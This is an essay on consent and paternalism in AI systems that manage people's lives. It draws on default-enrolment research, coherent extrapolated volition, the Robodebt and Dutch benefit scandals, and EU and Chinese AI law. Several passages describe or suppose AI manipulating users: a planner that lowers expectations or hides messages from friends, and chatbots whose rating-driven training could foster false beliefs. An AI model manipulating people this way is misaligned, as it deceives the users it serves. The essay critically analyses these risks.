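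| Tacit | She didn't cancel a check-up the planner booked | Small arrangements that she can easily undo |
| Hypothetical | Nobody asked her, but she would agree if she knew the facts | Urgent help when nobody can ask her |
| Majority | The city voted for the planner | Decisions that residents have to make together |
| Advance | In January she told it not to let her drop her course in June | Limited rules that she set for herself |

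Actual consent justifies the most, if it is genuine. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) lists three requirements from medical ethics: the person must be capable of deciding, have adequate information and choose voluntarily. The resident could easily meet all three for a diet plan or a course in accounting. Family life is harder, because she can't consent for her partner. If she needs the planner to qualify for a subsidised flat, her choice is also hardly voluntary.

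### What a majority can agree to

A majority vote for the planner expresses the consent of the people who voted for it, but not of those who voted against it. The vote could still justify spending tax money on the planner, or letting it set the timetable at a public college, because residents need a single answer to such questions. But each resident can decide separately when to have children, so a majority can't consent to a pregnancy on a resident's behalf.

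Some surveys suggest that many people would accept an even larger role for AI. In a study published in 2021, the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about giving some of the seats in their national parliament to an AI with access to their data. In Europe, 51 per cent were in favour. Support there was highest in Spain, at 66 per cent, while 69 per cent of British respondents were against. In China 75 per cent were in favour, and in the United States 60 per cent were against.

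The question combined two proposals, so someone who just wanted fewer politicians had a reason to say yes. Two years earlier, when the same centre asked Europeans about letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, only a quarter were in favour. Views may have shifted in between, but the wording probably mattered too. Both surveys came before ChatGPT, so they are poor evidence of what people think in 2026. Neither question specified who would program the AI or whether voters could take the seats back, and people would need to know both before they could consent.

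### Silence under a default

John Locke argued in 1689 that people tacitly consent to a government's laws by enjoying its protection, even if they only travel on its roads. David Hume replied in 1748 that one might as well say a man who was carried onto a ship asleep accepts the captain's authority by staying aboard, though he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

Hume's objection may still apply to the resident. She can leave the planner's arrangements with one click, but people often stay with a default even when leaving is easy. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied an American company that began enrolling new employees automatically in its 401(k), a workplace pension, instead of requiring them to sign up. Automatic enrolment more than doubled participation among new employees, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*.

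Many of these employees kept both the contribution rate and the fund the company had picked, a combination very few people hired earlier had chosen. As a result, many missed part of the money the company would have added if they had saved more. Econlib's *nudge and stuck* (2011) quotes Madrian and Shea on simulations from an earlier version of their paper. These suggested that automatic enrolment might even reduce total savings after a few years, compared with a plan that made employees choose. That could happen if enough people who would have chosen a high rate stayed at a low one.

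Suppose that 40 out of 100 employees join a pension when they have to sign up, and 85 stay in when the company enrols them. If nobody does the opposite of what the default encourages, the 100 divide into three groups:

- 40 join under either rule.
- 15 stay out under either rule.
- 85 − 40 = 45 do whatever the default is.

Only 40 of the pension's 85 members, or 47 per cent, would have joined if they hadn't been enrolled by default. If silence counts as consent, the other 45 agree to the pension when enrolment is the default and agree to have no pension when it isn't. They may be glad to be in, but their silence isn't evidence of it.

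Madrian and Shea found that some employees seemed to take the default as investment advice, which is another reason to doubt that silence means consent. The resident might likewise keep a fertility appointment because she wrongly assumes a doctor thought she needed one.

Automatic enrolment may still be a good policy, because many people need a pension and can move or stop their contributions. But it has to be justified by its results rather than by the claim that people agreed to it. The same is true of a check-up that the planner books for the resident. For anything that would be hard to undo, the city could ask her and do nothing until she answers.

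### Being glad afterwards

A defender of an AI planner might set aside how a woman came under its management and ask whether she is glad of it five years later. If she is healthier, has a new qualification and loves her two-year-old, it seems pedantic to object that she never formally agreed.

People's consent is hard to rely on because their preferences adapt to their circumstances. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen cited a health survey done in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only about one in forty widows did. Sen considered widows a particularly deprived group, and they seem to have learned to expect very little.

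The fox and the widows adapted without anyone planning it. An AI planner that talks to the resident every day could make her satisfied directly, by lowering her expectations or praising whatever she has just done. If it did, the city could learn very little from her satisfaction about whether the planner was good for her.

Suppose half of all planners serve their users well, and 90 per cent of users approve of a good planner and 30 per cent of a bad one. Learning that a user approves then raises the chance that her planner is good from 50 per cent to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent. If bad planners can persuade 85 per cent of their users to approve, her approval raises the chance only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.85), or 51 per cent.

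A preference can be legitimate even if someone else helped to create it. Teachers give pupils a taste for poetry, and most parents come to love children they were unsure about having. The philosopher John Christman suggested looking at how a person came to have a preference, and whether she would have resisted the process if she had paid attention to it. A woman would probably be pleased to learn that good teaching had led her to love poetry, but she might feel differently if she learned that the planner had kept her from seeing messages from her childless friends. The test is useful, but it works only if she finds out what the planner did and can still judge it independently. Spending a few months without the planner before anyone asks her would help her do that.

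### People who already hand over decisions

Chatbot users already leave some personal decisions to AI. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that might lead people to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgments that weren't their own, or act against their values. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and Claude models classified the conversations.

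Even the most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in only about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). But a moderate or severe risk of some kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about health and wellness, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Two of the three areas in the resident's planner are therefore among the riskiest.

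In some of the most extreme conversations, people asked the chatbot whether to shower or eat first, or called it "Master" and requested its permission. Others sent romantic messages exactly as the chatbot had written them. Some regretted this at once, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Most of these figures measure the risk that something would go wrong. The researchers found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of the 1.5 million conversations, about 270, and had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent, about 720. The true numbers are probably higher, since people who regret taking the chatbot's advice may not go back and tell it.

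Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which people had actually come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average only where people showed signs of having acted or made moral judgments against their own values, and those signs often included regret. A company that relied on user ratings could therefore detect the harms that people notice, but it would miss the others and might train its chatbot to cause more of them.

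The evidence has several weaknesses. People rated whole conversations and chose which ones to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. The researchers report that over 95 per cent of Claude's classifications were within one level of a human's, but there were only four levels, from none to severe, so a classifier could often confuse mild with moderate and still get that score. They also looked at each conversation separately, so they can't tell a woman who asked for help with one difficult message from one who asks for help with all of them.

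Sharma and colleagues accept that some people may want to defer, and that deferring isn't harmful in itself. A patient who follows her doctor's instructions may be acting on her own values. Their results show that when someone asks for guidance and rates it well, that isn't enough to establish that the guidance served them, but the results don't show that people can't consent to guidance.

### What she would agree to if she knew more

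People's actual answers can be ill-informed or manipulated, so some writers prefer to ask what people would agree to under better conditions. Doctors do this when an unconscious patient needs surgery. They assume she would want to live, and almost everyone accepts this because nobody can ask her.

Appealing to what people would have agreed to is much less convincing when somebody could ask them. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who defined paternalism) imagined owning a painting that he would have sold for $100 on Monday, before he learned that it was valuable. It wouldn't be fair to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed on Monday. What he would have agreed to may be a clue to what is fair, but it doesn't bind him as a real agreement would.

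The most ambitious version of hypothetical consent covers all of humanity. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred still seems to want box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same reasoning to humanity as a whole, so a powerful AI would act on what a wiser humanity would want.

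Predicting what someone would want is harder than the example of the boxes suggests. Yudkowsky distinguishes conclusions by their "distance" from the person. Fred would accept a short-distance conclusion as soon as someone explained it. A medium-distance conclusion would seem obvious to him only after long education and argument, and a long-distance one would be incomprehensible. The planner makes a short-distance prediction if it predicts that the resident would take a different bus if she knew about the roadworks, but a much longer-distance one if it predicts that she would want a child if she were wiser.

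A planner that acts on what a woman would want if she knew more has to decide what to correct. With accurate figures on age and fertility, she might want a child soon. If she also vividly imagined how tired her sister has been since giving birth, she might prefer to wait. Without her anxiety about money she might go ahead, and without her wish to please her parents she might never have a child at all. Each of these changes could pass for a correction, so the planner could reach almost any answer by choosing which to make. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who is curious about a mathematical puzzle. Education can give people new wants as well as better ways to satisfy old ones, so there may be no single answer to what a person would want if she knew more, because it would depend on what she learned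 first.

Yudkowsky answers that people's own wishes should settle the method too. If the resident wants her anxiety ignored, the AI should ignore it. But the AI needs a method for finding out whether she would want that, and its programmers have to supply this first method. Yudkowsky knows that calling a program a method for finding out what Fred wants doesn't make it one. He jokes that he could give that name to a program that imagines Fred as a potted plant and interprets the waving of the leaves.

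Combining everyone's wishes raises the same problem on a larger scale. Yudkowsky says a weak and confused preference of 60 per cent of humanity might give way to a strong and clear one of 10 per cent. He gives no formula, but if the strengths were added up, each person in the minority would have to care at least six times as much as each person in the majority. Weighting preferences by strength could protect people who are certain they don't want children. But people would have to trust the machine's estimate of how strongly everybody would feel, which they couldn't check as they can a vote count.

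Yudkowsky's safeguards are more persuasive than his method. He says the AI should listen carefully for "no" and be cautious about saying "yes", so that it needs much stronger evidence to push people towards a particular future than to stop them from making a mistake. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop rather than guess. Between humans, he thinks Fred's refusal settles the matter if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees. He makes an exception for a genie powerful enough to grant Fred a fatal wish, which he says requires different precautions.

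The city's planner is more like an official than a genie. If it predicts that the resident would want a child, it can tell her why. If she listens and says no, the prediction doesn't give the city authority to continue. The ideal chooser that Sunstein uses to judge recommendations has the same limit. It can help the planner decide what to suggest, but it can't replace the resident's consent.

### Guidance that people authorise

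A middle position would let AI promote good lives, provided that the people concerned choose the goals. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should both prevent harm and build AI that actively helps people flourish. They define flourishing broadly as living well, which includes health, purpose and close relationships. Their team includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

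"Consented guidance" means that a person authorises an AI system to help her act on her deeper goals, whereas "technocratic imposition" means that somebody else defines or enforces those goals for her. If a resident tells her city's AI planner that she wants to become an accountant and asks it to discourage her from skipping classes, the planner is guiding her with her consent. If the city adds "become a parent" to her goals, it is imposing a goal on her. She should also be free to choose a plain assistant that does what she asks and doesn't try to guide her long-term development.

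This is more attractive than hypothetical consent, because she can correct it. But Laukkonen and colleagues also want systems to resist her short-term preferences, when necessary, for the sake of long-term goals she has stated. They ask what should happen if the system's view of her flourishing contradicts her own, and who has the standing to define flourishing, but leave both questions open. She may, for example, start skipping accounting classes because she is lazy, or because she has realised that she hates accounting. A system that always holds her to her stated goal will be helpful in the first case but oppressive in the second.

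A deeper worry is that authorising a system may weaken a person's ability to reconsider. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a version of this, which they call the "autonomy trap", among people who agree to let AI companies use their data. Someone who shares her financial history, for example, may help to build a system that later classifies her as a bad risk and refuses her a loan. Her free choice then limits her later choices in ways she couldn't have foreseen. Pistilli and Trevelin add that she can't fully withdraw her consent, because it is very hard to remove the influence of her data from a trained model.

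The argument extends fairly naturally to an AI planner. In January a resident lets it see her sleep and spending records so that it can suggest a bedtime. By June it has used them to predict that she would fail a difficult course, and it has stopped recommending such courses. She agreed to the first use but never considered the second. If she cancels the service, she will still have any habits and expectations it has given her.

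But losing later options can't be enough to make consent invalid, because marriages and mortgages also reduce people's options. A mortgage borrower knows roughly what she is giving up, and the lender can't extend the terms to other parts of her life, whereas the planner's terms may change every time it learns something new about the person it manages. The autonomy trap is therefore a good reason to reject permanent, all-inclusive consent covering health, study and family life, but a much weaker reason to reject consent to a particular use of data that the person understands and can end.

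The strongest challenge to user authorisation comes from *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which is about AI that talks warmly to people and remembers their lives. The paper presents an ethical framework rather than new data. Such a system can present one option as the caring choice, and a user may adopt it without noticing any pressure. A user may also hand over small decisions one at a time until she no longer works out her own reasons.

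Xu and colleagues point out that a woman whose violent partner has told her what to say may appear to consent and may state her decision firmly. A woman who has gradually handed over her judgment may also appear to consent, and may be entirely satisfied. Xu and colleagues conclude that in situations like these a system should "never treat agreement as authorization".

Taken literally, that rule would leave a vulnerable person unable to authorise anything. Someone else would have to decide what was good for her, which is the paternalism that consent was supposed to prevent. Xu and colleagues also ask designers to respect people's own accounts of their situation, which is hard to do while giving no weight to their agreement.

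Their more useful suggestion is to examine how a person reached her decision: whether she had real alternatives, whether her reasons were her own, and whether she could have disagreed. The city can't easily judge her reasons, but it can check whether residents who refuse the planner get the same housing and medical care as everyone else, and whether the planner stops when they say no. It can also treat "yes" and "no" differently, as Yudkowsky recommends. If a resident refuses, the planner should stop, even if her reasons seem poor. If she agrees to something serious after months of warm conversation with the planner, someone else should ask her again.

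### Binding oneself in advance

Sometimes people want a system to ignore their later refusal. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them, and orders them not to untie him when he begs. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), by Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin, describes a test of a milder version at a bank in the Philippines. The bank offered some customers an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Of these customers, 28 per cent opened one. After a year, average savings in the whole group offered the account had grown by about 80 percentage points more than in a control group.

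The resident might bind herself in the same way by telling the planner to block food deliveries after ten at night, or to stop her from dropping her accounting course in the week before an exam. These instructions respect her autonomy because she has foreseen a particular temptation and decided how to deal with it. But most of the Philippine customers turned down the locked account, so a city has no reason to assume that people generally want to be bound.

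Dutch law allows people with a recurring mental illness to sign a statement, while they are well, authorising treatment that they expect to refuse during a future episode. The statement specifies the treatment and the circumstances in which it may be given. Like Odysseus, they expect their judgment to fail for a while and then recover.

A resident might tell her AI planner in January to hold her to a plan of getting pregnant by December, whatever she says later. If she changes her mind in June, she may have lost her nerve, but she may also have learned something about her partner or herself. The planner can remind her of her January instruction but shouldn't enforce it, because her June decision is at least as likely to be the better informed one, and she is the one who would be pregnant.

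Derek Parfit described an even harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman expects to inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals with age, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. In middle age he does ask, because his values have changed, though he is sober and well. Many readers feel that his wife should keep her promise, partly because the land would go to people who need it. If he had instead made her promise to control his diet and friendships for the rest of his life, few would think that the promise gave her the right to do so.

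Mill thought that nobody could validly sell himself into slavery. He argued that people should respect a man's choices for the sake of his freedom, and that a man who sells himself gives up all his later freedom. The principle of freedom, he wrote, "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". Robert Nozick disagreed and thought that a free society would let people make such a contract. He might also argue that the resident can give a machine permanent control of her life because it is her own.

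One view is that a person's consent justifies the machine's control because it expresses what she wants. If she later wants to leave, the machine would be ruling her against her will, with only her earlier decision to justify it. Promises also bind people who have changed their minds, but usually within limits. If a singer breaks a contract, English and American courts may make her pay damages or forbid her to sing for a rival, but they generally won't order her to sing.

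Some consent has permanent results. A woman who agrees to sterilisation may never be able to reverse it, and a man who donates a kidney can't get it back. But both can withdraw until the operation begins, and the surgeon has no authority over them afterwards. Permanent consent to a manager would differ because it would cover decisions that nobody had yet thought of. Adults can reasonably accept an irreversible result that they understand, but they have no comparable reason to accept a manager they can never dismiss.

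Even a unanimous vote for such a manager would lose its force as the voters died. Suppose that everyone lives to 90, people can vote from 18, and there are equal numbers of people of every age. The voters' ages then span 72 years. After 36 years, half of the voters have died, and half of the adults never had a vote on the manager. After 72 years, none of the voters are left. The AI Nanny that Goertzel proposed could stay in charge for 200 years, and for the last 128 it would govern only people who never had a vote on it.

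## Whether law and design can limit a benevolent manager

A right to dismiss a manager doesn't prevent the harm the manager does before it is dismissed. Democracies rely on courts, ombudsmen and elected representatives to prevent that harm. Australia and the Netherlands had all three, yet automated benefit systems in both countries demanded money from innocent people for years.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency used an automated scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to find people who had under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the agency had only the totals, often for a whole year, that employers reported to the tax office. The software spread each total evenly over the fortnights and treated the average as the person's real income in each one.

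Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses her job, and correctly reports no income for the 13 fortnights she then spends on benefit. Averaging her income over the year assigns $1,000 to every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150, the software calculates that the agency overpaid her by 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = $425 a fortnight. It bills her for 13 × $425 = $5,525, although she owes nothing.

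Before Robodebt, the agency had also compared tax and benefit records, but its staff had checked about 20,000 files a year by hand and asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. The Royal Commission found that staff had deliberately left their phone number off the letters to make people respond online. According to its overview, which barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length, only about 40 per cent of people had made contact in the pilots. When people did not respond, the agency used the average. By late January 2017, it had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online scheme.

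Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The royal commission linked the scheme to at least three suicides.

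Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, gave the first of five rulings that the debts were unlawful. The agency neither changed the scheme nor appealed. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal would have made the cases public. Without one, the agency could keep losing cases without other recipients hearing about it. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister cites the Commission's count of 424 cases in which the tribunal objected to averaging. The manager of the agency's appeals branch told the Commission that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year.

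The Ombudsman also investigated, and concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another official had misled colleagues who were preparing the original proposal for cabinet. The government stopped using averages as sole proof of debt only after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019, two and a half years after Carney's first ruling, that aspects of the practice were unlawful.

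The government had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Repayments and compensation have instead brought the cost to A$2.4 billion, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. A court did not approve the latest settlement until 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

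### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and often checked it years later. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) describes the "all or nothing" rule the office applied when it found an error. Parents could lose the whole year's allowance over a missing signature or a small shortfall in their own contribution.

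Suppose a year's childcare cost €10,000, of which the state paid €9,000 and a mother should have paid €1,000 but paid only €700. Together they paid 97 per cent of the bill, so under a proportionate rule she would lose 3 per cent of her allowance and repay €270. The tax office demanded all €9,000. Poorer parents received larger allowances, so they usually faced larger demands. Officials readily suspected parents of malice or gross negligence, and those they suspected couldn't get a repayment plan based on what they could afford.

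A self-learning model helped to choose the suspects by scoring applications for risk. One of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the data protection authority later found discriminatory. But officials did the extra checks, and they also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childcare agency. A less biased model would have spread suspicion more fairly, but the penalty would have been just as harsh.

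In 2004, advisers recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet refused, in effect because an office handling so many payments had to work like a machine. Parents didn't get the exception in court either. The government's own lawyer had suggested in 2009 that officials could reduce allowances proportionately, but the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted the strict rule. Officials then told a minister that the law left them no alternative. The court changed its position only in October 2019, seven years after officials had first warned that minister about the consequences, and it apologised in 2021, as DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court apologises to childcare benefit scandal victims* (2021) reports. A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blamed the cabinet, parliament and the courts, and warned that the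 underlying causes remained.

About 69,000 people applied for redress, and the government recognised more than 43,000 as victims, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). Some had lost homes or jobs, and some of their children had gone into care. But NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports insiders' claims that at least 20,000 of those compensated were not victims. The government had counted parents as victims if they said the tax office had stopped their allowance without a warning letter. Records of the letters existed, but politicians reportedly blocked their use because they feared treating parents unfairly again. The ministry did not explicitly deny the claim, but said it couldn't know the number without reassessing every file.

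Every recognised victim received at least €30,000, so the insiders' figure would mean at least €600 million in mistaken payments. About 9,000 parents were still waiting for a committee to assess further losses. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) estimated that these assessments would take another 15 years and asked the parents to choose a faster procedure. One such procedure handles about 300 claims a month but needs to handle 675 a month to finish by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

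Robodebt and the Dutch fraud checks were meant to recover money, so a defender of benevolent machines can fairly say they don't show what a kind manager would do. The Dutch compensation scheme is a closer comparison, because its organisers wanted to be generous. If the insiders are right, the organisers didn't check whether the money was going to the right people because they wanted to be generous.

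### China's social credit system

Scholars such as Rogier Creemers and Vincent Brussee describe China's social credit system as a loose collection of databases, blacklists and local experiments, much of it concerned with whether companies obey regulations. Officials do much of the work with ordinary records and little AI. The scholars have found no national system that uses AI to give every citizen a single score, though many people outside China believe there is one, and that the score falls if citizens jaywalk and rises if they praise the Communist Party.

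The best-known blacklist names people who haven't complied with a court judgment, usually by failing to pay a debt they could afford. People on it can't buy plane or high-speed train tickets, or send their children to expensive private schools.

Some Chinese local governments have scored their residents. In 2010, Suining county in Jiangsu province gave people 1,000 points each, deducted points for offences, and graded residents from A to D. State media criticised the scheme. Rongcheng later ran a similar one, but such pilots usually offered modest rewards and had little effect on most people's lives. Since 2020 the central government has limited which behaviour local authorities may count and which penalties they may impose.

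A government that controls the news about its own system can't treat public support for it as informed consent. Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users in 2018 for *China's social credit systems and public opinion*, and 80 per cent approved of social credit. In a later experiment by Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao, Chinese students who learned that the system could be used for repression supported it less.

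### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. One ban covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice likely to cause significant harm. Another covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm.

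The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring applies to systems that rate people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics. It forbids using those ratings to treat people badly in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or out of proportion to what they did. The Act also bans AI that infers emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission reads this second ban as covering software that infers boredom from camera images of pupils' faces, but not software that infers frustration from the words a pupil types.

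Other uses are legal but "high-risk". In education, they include AI that decides admissions, marks work or assesses what level of education a pupil should get. In public services, they include AI that decides who is eligible for benefits, housing assistance or healthcare, or that reclaims benefits. Developers must manage risks, check their data and keep records, and organisations that use the systems must have people able to overrule them. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a system.

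These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The bans described above were already in force.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so an organisation can't avoid the rule just by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. But the rule has exceptions for explicit consent and for contracts that need such decisions, and a government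 can pass a law authorising them if it includes suitable safeguards.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China has regulated a different risk, that people will become attached to AI. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. That month, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* that the two companies, among the country's largest technology firms, were withdrawing some products.

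In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would bar companies from designing conversational AI services to control people's psychology or replace their relationships with other people. Companies would have to remind users that they were talking to a machine, prompt them to take a break after two hours, and make it easy to leave. These rules would go further than European law in protecting people from AI that influences them through warm conversation. But they would have little effect on software that scores households without talking to anyone, and they would not stop the state from promoting its own aims for the population.

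### Testing the rules on a well-meant system

Suppose the city with falling births is in the European Union and wants to use two systems. One encourages residents, including the undecided 29-year-old, to start a family, and the other advises pupils on what to study. The officials believe both systems help people.

| Rule | System that steers births | System that steers study |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | Covers deception likely to cause significant harm, but probably not friendly reminders | Probably doesn't cover frequent praise for nursing |
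| EU ban on exploiting vulnerability | Might cover a cash offer timed for when a tenant is behind on rent | Might cover pressure that works because the pupil is a child |
| EU ban on social scoring | Might cover a low housing priority for people who seem unlikely to have children | Might cover closing courses to pupils because of their parents' debts |
| EU ban on inferring emotions | Doesn't apply at home | Covers cameras that look for boredom in class |
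| EU high-risk duties | Cover decisions on benefits and housing assistance, but not general advice | Cover admissions, marking and assigning a level |
| EU rule on solely automated decisions | Covers the refusal of a flat | Covers the refusal of a place, but not advice a pupil can ignore |
| China's draft rules on human-like AI | Cover an assistant that builds an emotional bond | Cover a tutor that acts as a friend |

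European law is strictest about decisions on access, such as who gets a flat, and regulates recommendations and defaults much less. A resident whose AI assistant steered her towards having a child would have difficulty using the ban on manipulation against it, because she would have to show that it impaired her judgment and that significant harm was likely. Few courts would want to call the birth of a child she came to love a harm.

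Social scoring could also be hard to prove. The city may reasonably give larger flats to larger families, since they need the space. Giving larger flats to people whom software expects to have children is much harder to defend, but the city could call it planning for future need.

Even the high-risk duties mostly concern how well a system works. A system could have accurate data, good records and attentive supervisors and still be used to meet a birth target. The European Union also lets each member state decide how far regulators can fine public bodies, so a city that breaks the rules might risk less than a company would.

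Lawyers have tended to ignore gentler methods such as nudges, because anyone who can opt out of a default will struggle to challenge it in court. Bresciani and Zullo argue that where a constitution protects a choice, such as whether to accept medical treatment, a nudge that does more than inform should count as an interference that the state has to justify. Courts would have to protect people from pressure to use a right as well as from pressure not to use it. On that principle, the city would have to justify booking the resident a fertility appointment, even though she could cancel it with one click.

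They also argue from equality, because some people are much easier to nudge than others. If a default mostly changes the behaviour of tired or poorly educated residents, the city is in practice treating them differently, although everyone has the same button to press.

### What developers tell their models

The city will probably buy its AI from a company that has its own rules about how its models treat people. In January 2026, Anthropic published a document it calls a constitution, which describes the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models. It wants Claude to care about people's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. If a legal activity endangers only the person who wants to do it, Claude should generally respect that person's choice. Anthropic also warns Claude against influencing people in ways Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

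In its equivalent, the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to help people pursue their own goals and not to steer them in pursuit of an agenda, whether by manipulation or by emphasising some facts and hiding others. It also says it won't let anyone use its models to manipulate people on a large scale or undermine their autonomy.

The two documents mostly agree, but Anthropic gives its models more responsibility for judging what is good for someone in the long run. That could make Claude a better adviser to a man who is working himself to exhaustion, but Claude may also misjudge what is good for him.

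Both companies let customers adapt the models. Under Anthropic's rules, the city could tell Claude to discuss only housing. If the resident asked about contraception, Claude should still tell her that it can't help with that, so she can ask somewhere else. The city couldn't tell Claude to deceive her against her interests. But it could ask for a cheerful assistant that often mentions family life, and the city might sincerely believe this was good for her. The model would have to decide when encouragement had become manipulation, often without being told how many other reminders the city had sent her.

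A government may also want a model without these limits. Anthropic says its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. In February 2026, the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to accept any lawful use of its models. When the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, the department moved to label it a supply-chain risk. A city has less power over suppliers than the Pentagon, but it can choose a more compliant company, or download an open model and retrain it. A developer's rules can protect the resident only while the city uses that developer's models, and only as far as the training works.

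### Safeguards and their costs

Six safeguards could fill some of these gaps. The first is to show people the reasons for a decision or recommendation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. This answers Danaher's objection that citizens can't take part in decisions they don't understand. It would also reveal when personal advice served a population aim, provided the city had to disclose that it wanted more births. But people can exploit published rules, for example by claiming to want children in order to get a bigger flat. A language model can also give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision, so experts would need the system's records as well as its explanations.

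Governments don't always disclose that they automate decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports on a review of 23 Australian agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. In October 2025, two years after the Royal Commission, only four disclosed that they were doing so.

Letting people refuse without a penalty answers the objection that nobody has really consented. For important matters, the city could also require people to choose actively instead of leaving them with a default, a proposal by Robert Lepenies and Magdalena Malecka that Bresciani and Zullo discuss. The city would then miss some of its targets, and residents would have to make more decisions. The right to refuse can't cover taxes or basic schooling, which work only if people can't simply decline.

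People also need a way to appeal to a person who can change the decision. This answers much of Pettit's objection to power that nobody can contest. Robodebt's victims could appeal to a tribunal, and many won, but their victories didn't help anyone else. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 2 per cent wrong. If one in ten of the 2,000 people affected appeals and wins, 1,800 errors remain. Whenever the agency loses an appeal, it therefore has to look for the same fault in other cases and publish the ruling so that others can use it. It should also suspend any demand for money while an appeal is under way.

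The main cost is staff. If 3,000 people appeal each year, including some whose decisions were correct, and each case takes five hours, the agency needs about ten full-time reviewers. The reviewers also need the authority to overrule decisions. Since November 2025, Australia has used software to classify how much support older people should get at home, and assessors who thought it was wrong couldn't overrule it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The Senate had passed a bill to let them do so, but the lower house had not yet passed it when iTnews reported. An independent member introduced a broader bill on automated decisions on 7 September 2026, and it was also still before parliament (OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026)).

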